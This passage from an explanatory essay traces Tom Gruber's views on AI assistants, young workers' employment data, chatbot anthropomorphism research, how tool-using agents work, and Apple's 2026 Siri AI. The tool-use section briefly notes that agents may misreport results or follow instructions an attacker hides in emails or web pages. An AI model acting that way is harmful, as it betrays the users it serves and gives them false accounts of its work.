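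Cheyer and Gruber were also impressed by different things. Common sense consists largely of regularities that appear millions of times in a model's training text, such as the fact that restaurants serve food and take bookings. Court citations and the closing days of small restaurants are particular facts that may appear there once or never, so a model can be very good at common sense and unreliable about these facts.

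A harsher line above Gruber's published speech describes chatbots as "idiotic in other realms of intelligence". That is no longer true of AI in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard type of logic problem, grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed it or a stronger version of it. The refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step and reject a fluent argument that is wrong.

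The result fits much better with Gruber's prediction, in the same speech, that money spent on computing power would help "to solve problems that humans cannot solve today". The result does less to settle his worry about truth, because no program can check a biography or a news summary the way Lean checks a proof.

### A team to manage

Gruber kept using the savant label throughout 2024. *From Siri to AI Agents and Beyond*, a keynote he gave in Auckland that November, still covered it, along with the hallucination problem (Gruber, 2024). By then he was also advising people on how to work with a savant.

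Most of the advice comes from *Humanistic AI*, the written summary of a June 2024 webinar for IDEO U, an online design school. Gruber recommended treating AI as a team to manage rather than an oracle. The team's members will contradict each other, so the user has to weigh their answers, as when mentoring students or leading a creative group. Giving the AI distinct roles, such as a sceptic and a creative, can help. Gruber hoped the partnership would make people better, "not by replacing us in the chair, but by sitting with us".

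Looking for contradictions is a sensible way to catch some hallucinations. Anyone who asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times would have noticed from the conflicting answers that it was guessing. But agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. When Kalai and colleagues asked the same model how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered two or three in all ten trials, but the right answer is one. A manager who does not know the subject and has no independent way to check could easily accept a mistake that the whole team shares.

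Gruber also warned against putting AI in charge of complex operations, such as financial services or programming environments, just because it talks well. A talking chimpanzee might seem intelligent, but nobody should let it fly an airplane. He reasoned that developers had trained these systems to produce language, not to do those jobs. The warning therefore applies less to a system that its developers have trained and tested on the job itself.

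## AI agents, work and the rebuilt Siri, 2025–2026

Gruber (2025) gave the May commencement speech at Loyola University New Orleans, where he had studied psychology. In the speech, *Anxiety and Opportunity for College Graduates of 2025*, he said AI would soon be able to automate much of the work new graduates traditionally do. He also said that "knowing things" would lose market value in the coming years as AI became "a reliable source of specialized knowledge".

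Six months earlier, in Auckland, he was still calling AI a language savant, and he had not given up that view. *Navigating AI in 2025* (Cameron, 2025), a webinar summary published four weeks after the speech, quotes him as saying that "AI doesn't know truth from fiction". The two statements are compatible if the speech was a forecast and the webinar described the present. But in 2023 he had called this ignorance an inherent limitation that bigger models alone would not fix, and he did not tell the graduates what he now expected to fix it. His career advice also assumed that AI would keep making mistakes, because the work he suggested to the graduates included catching them.

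### Can beginners manage AI agents?

That job was to manage AI agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out a task in several steps. Gruber argued that good managers can delegate a task because they already know how to do it. Graduates have learned to search for information, analyse it and write it up, so they can hand this work to agents and notice results that can't be right. His example was a communications graduate who might once have written content for a brand, one piece at a time. With agents to research trends, analyse engagement and draft ideas, the same graduate could work as a content strategist and judge which ideas suited the brand and its audience.

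The example also shows the weakness of the advice. Gruber's content strategist understands the brand's voice and the psychology and culture of its markets. People usually learn these things by writing for a brand, one piece at a time, while an editor corrects them. A degree teaches general research skills but rarely how to spot an alarming clause in a lease or an odd figure in a client's accounts. If managers must already know how to do the work, most beginners are ready to supervise only the parts of a job that resemble coursework.

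Some work is much easier to check than to do. A beginner can look up whether the cases cited in a legal brief exist, or run a program's tests, without being able to write either the brief or the program. Beginners could also learn from agents by attempting a task first and then comparing their result with the agent's. But there may be fewer jobs for them. If one graduate with a team of agents can do the work of five, employers will hire as many graduates as before only if they want five times as much work done.

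Gruber's broader advice to graduates was to "optimize your life for human agency", meaning to keep their options open and be able to choose among them with awareness. This is sensible for an individual, but in 2019 he had asked companies to measure human benefit as well as profit, and now he was asking graduates to adapt to whatever the companies built. He may have changed his advice because he was speaking to graduates rather than employers.

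### Young workers since ChatGPT

The most detailed data on how young workers have fared come from the payroll company ADP, in records that cover millions of US workers up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found a gap for young workers, but no similar gap for experienced workers and no widespread job losses across the economy.

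Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most AI-exposed of five groups of occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a 15% shortfall a year earlier. The shortfall arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them.

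The declines were concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising where they use it more to complement workers. This gives some support to Gruber's distinction between automation and augmentation, which can otherwise seem vague. He also seems to have been right about "knowing things". Employment fell among young workers in jobs that depend on codified knowledge, which textbooks teach, but rose among experienced workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and mentorship. So far, people who already had experience have benefited, rather than new graduates managing AI. If employers keep hiring fewer beginners, it is unclear where the next generation will get that experience.

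Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the trends also began before generative AI was widely used.

Statistics Canada was more sceptical. Its new study found little sign that AI was responsible for the fall in youth hiring in Canada, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Likewise, an earlier study for the agency, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Academica's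 *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, but also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree than for those with one. If AI were mainly taking graduates' work, one would expect weaker growth among people with degrees.

The Canadian youth labour market clearly has other problems. In *The Weakest Link*, Royer and Tapp (2026) found the weakness concentrated among teenagers, with unemployment above 20% at ages 15 to 19 by mid-2026. Few teenagers do the work Gruber was describing. The Bank of Canada found a pattern like the American one, in which unemployed people have found it harder to get work in highly exposed occupations, while job losses and departures have stayed about equal. But it measured the change since 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

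Gruber predicted what AI would be able to do, not how many graduates employers would hire. AI could gain those abilities well before they had much effect on graduate hiring. The American gap is large and still widening, so AI is a plausible cause of at least part of it. The Canadian findings are a good reason not to blame AI for every fall in youth hiring.

### A social partner that says "I"

Loflin and Agrawal published a podcast conversation between Gruber and Ben Vigoda, a designer of AI chips and probabilistic models. Listings on Rephonic and Podimo place the episode between the autumn 2025 launch of the show, *Not Just AI*, and 19 January 2026. Gruber said the biggest shift since 2022 was that people now relate to AI as a social partner and not just as a tool. He thought this could make mental health support widely available, but that people might also become too attached to AI or misunderstand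 what it is. He wanted clear boundaries. For example, he said AI shouldn't call itself "I" or "me", because the words subtly change how people see the relationship.

Both the opportunity and the risk arise largely because people are more likely to confide in software that seems to care. Cheyer told the podcast Pioneers of AI that language models have learned how people communicate and can simulate empathy, which older systems could not do. He mentioned research comparing doctors' written replies to patients with those from a language model, and said the models came across as more empathetic in many cases. The host, Rana el Kaliouby, replied that a model has never felt pain, even when it says it feels someone's.

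A randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI offers evidence on the risk of attachment. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Across all conditions, people who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent, and to socialise less. But the researchers did not control how much each person used the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one makes people lonelier overall.

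*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn et al., 2024) tested the effect of "I" on 2,165 American adults, who interacted with a simulated language model that called itself either "I" or "the system", in text alone or in text with speech. People rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the model used "I", but only in one of the contexts tested. Adding speech had a broader effect, making the system seem more human and its information more accurate. These results give Gruber's rule some support, though a convincing voice may have more effect than the choice of pronoun.

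Siri would have broken the rule. In the webinar that Cameron summarised, Gruber said the team had deliberately given Siri no face or human-like persona, so that users would know they were dealing with a machine. But HuffPost reported in 2013 that Kittlaus and a designer had given it a dry wit and a vague awareness of popular culture, and that it once answered a question about gyms by remarking on the user's weak grip. Apple's version greeted people with "What can I help you with?" and spoke with the recorded voice of an actor, Susan Bennett, and the Computer History Museum refers to Siri as "her".

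Gruber may have changed his mind about this, or he may think the stakes have changed. He noted in the Vigoda conversation that early exchanges with Siri were short. A joke from an assistant that books tables is fairly harmless, but people can now talk to a chatbot about their troubles for hours.

### How a language model uses tools

The agents that Gruber wants graduates to manage need a way to act, because a language model on its own only produces text. Developers therefore give the model written descriptions of tools, such as a calendar, a restaurant search or a booking service. Each description covers what the tool does and what details it needs.

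Suppose a user asks such an assistant for a romantic Italian restaurant near the office, as Gruber asked Siri in 2010. The model might first write a request to the contacts tool for the office address. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the answer to the model's text. The model then writes a request for Italian restaurants near that address, and perhaps others for reviews and free tables. It continues until it can answer or needs to do something with consequences, such as making a reservation. A careful developer would have it ask the user first.

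Siri's engineers had to write down what a restaurant was and which services could help with one. A language model learns most of this knowledge from its training text, and it can combine tools in ways that no programmer planned. In 2014, Siri could not answer Cheyer's question about the weather where the user's sister lives. A model with the right tools can answer it with one request for her address and another for the forecast.

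Relying on a language model makes an assistant less predictable. The model may choose the wrong tool, invent a missing detail or misreport a result. It may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page it was only meant to read. Small error rates add up over several steps. Suppose a restaurant request takes eight API calls, as it could on the original Siri. If each call independently has a 95% chance of success and any failure ruins the result, the whole request succeeds about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). At 99% per call, it succeeds about 92% of the time. An agent can improve on this by trying again when it gets an error message, but it won't get one for a wrong address that looks right.

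Much of the integration work that Gruber once likened to assembling a 747 also still has to be done. Restaurants must provide an interface for software, and the assistant needs the user's logins, live information about free tables, and permission to pay. The Computer History Museum suggests that many of the Siri team's solutions may apply to today's agents.

Cheyer went further in the Pioneers of AI interview, apparently from 2026, saying that Siri and its successor Viv were "more agentic than any system we have today". In 2010 a user could book a table for three at 7pm and then say "make it 8", and Siri would change the booking. He thinks today's AI lacks an interface richer than chat, a platform that can carry out transactions with live data, and a business model that works for both users and service providers. People planning a holiday, for instance, want to look at photos and compare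 options, and a travel company does not want an unknown agent to copy its site and keep customers from visiting it.

His claim about agents is too sweeping, since by 2026 they were writing and running software over many steps, which neither Siri nor Viv could have done. It is more persuasive about everyday errands that involve other companies. Cheyer is not a neutral judge of the business question, because he has worked for the kind of travel company that agents might cut out. He sold his last startup to Airbnb, and Freethink described him in 2025 as Airbnb's vice president of AI experience.

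### Siri AI

Apple's attempt to turn Siri into such an assistant came late, after it announced some of the features in 2024 and then delayed them. It began releasing what it calls Siri AI on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, the new iPhone software, according to *They created Siri before Apple bought it*, a CNN report published by KSL. The feature was still in beta, and Apple (2026) had said in June that it would not initially be available on iPhones in the European Union or on any device in China.

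Siri AI can use what is on the screen, so someone who receives a text about a potluck can discuss with it what to bring and then save a recipe in the Notes app. It can search a user's messages, emails and photos for a hotel confirmation number or a restaurant that a friend recommended. This is a small part of the personal memory that Gruber predicted in 2017, because it covers only what is on the user's devices, not a whole life. Siri AI can also act in apps, for example by drafting an email or editing and sharing photos. When it drafts a message, it can imitate the way the user normally writes to the recipient.

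*Apple's New Siri AI Is Ready to Get Personal* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini helps power Siri's underlying model. This makes privacy harder to explain, because Apple is selling Siri partly on trust. Siri does some of the work on the device, including searching the user's own data. For heavier tasks, it sends only the relevant data to Private Cloud Compute, a server system that KSL says Apple has extended to Google's cloud. Apple says that nobody, including Apple, can access the personal data in these requests, that the servers do not store it, and that outside experts can check this. This is a serious attempt at the security that the personal memory Gruber proposed would need, although it does little to protect the friends whose messages Siri searches.

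Apple has also responded to worries about attachment. Craig Federighi, its head of software engineering, said the company had not designed the new Siri to be sycophantic and that it would resist attempts at romance (Moon, 2026, *Apple Says Siri AI Won't Suck Up To You*). This is close to the boundaries Gruber asked for, but it is Apple's description of its own product. At the same time, Apple gave Siri more expressive voices on its newer devices, and Cohn and colleagues' results suggest that speech makes software seem more human.

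Early tests involved modest tasks. CNN's reporter found that a beta version could locate a dentist's appointment from a text message, look up a band that a friend had recommended and save a recipe from Instagram. These tasks were useful, but they mostly involved finding and storing information, and none required Siri to buy or book anything from another company. The hosts of TWiT's *Intelligent Machines* (2026) discussed what worked, where Siri AI fell short and the confusion among developers, who have to make their apps work with it.

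The old Siri was particularly bad at holding a conversation. Nikola Mrkšić, a former Siri researcher, said in the Tom's Guide article *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT* that the assistant lost track of follow-up questions because Apple had built it for a very different era of AI. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 2010 app could handle follow-up questions like "How about San Francisco?" within its small set of subjects.

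Kittlaus and Cheyer told CNN that Apple was well placed to bring Siri closer to the "do engine" they had imagined, citing the App Store, the number of Apple devices in use and the company's attention to privacy. Neither has worked on Siri in more than a decade. Gruber does not appear to have commented publicly on Siri AI.

CNN suggested that the next major obstacle might be the industry's business model. The original Siri's commissions on completed bookings were one answer. But a company that makes money from ads in its app has less reason to let Siri do the job without the user opening the app.
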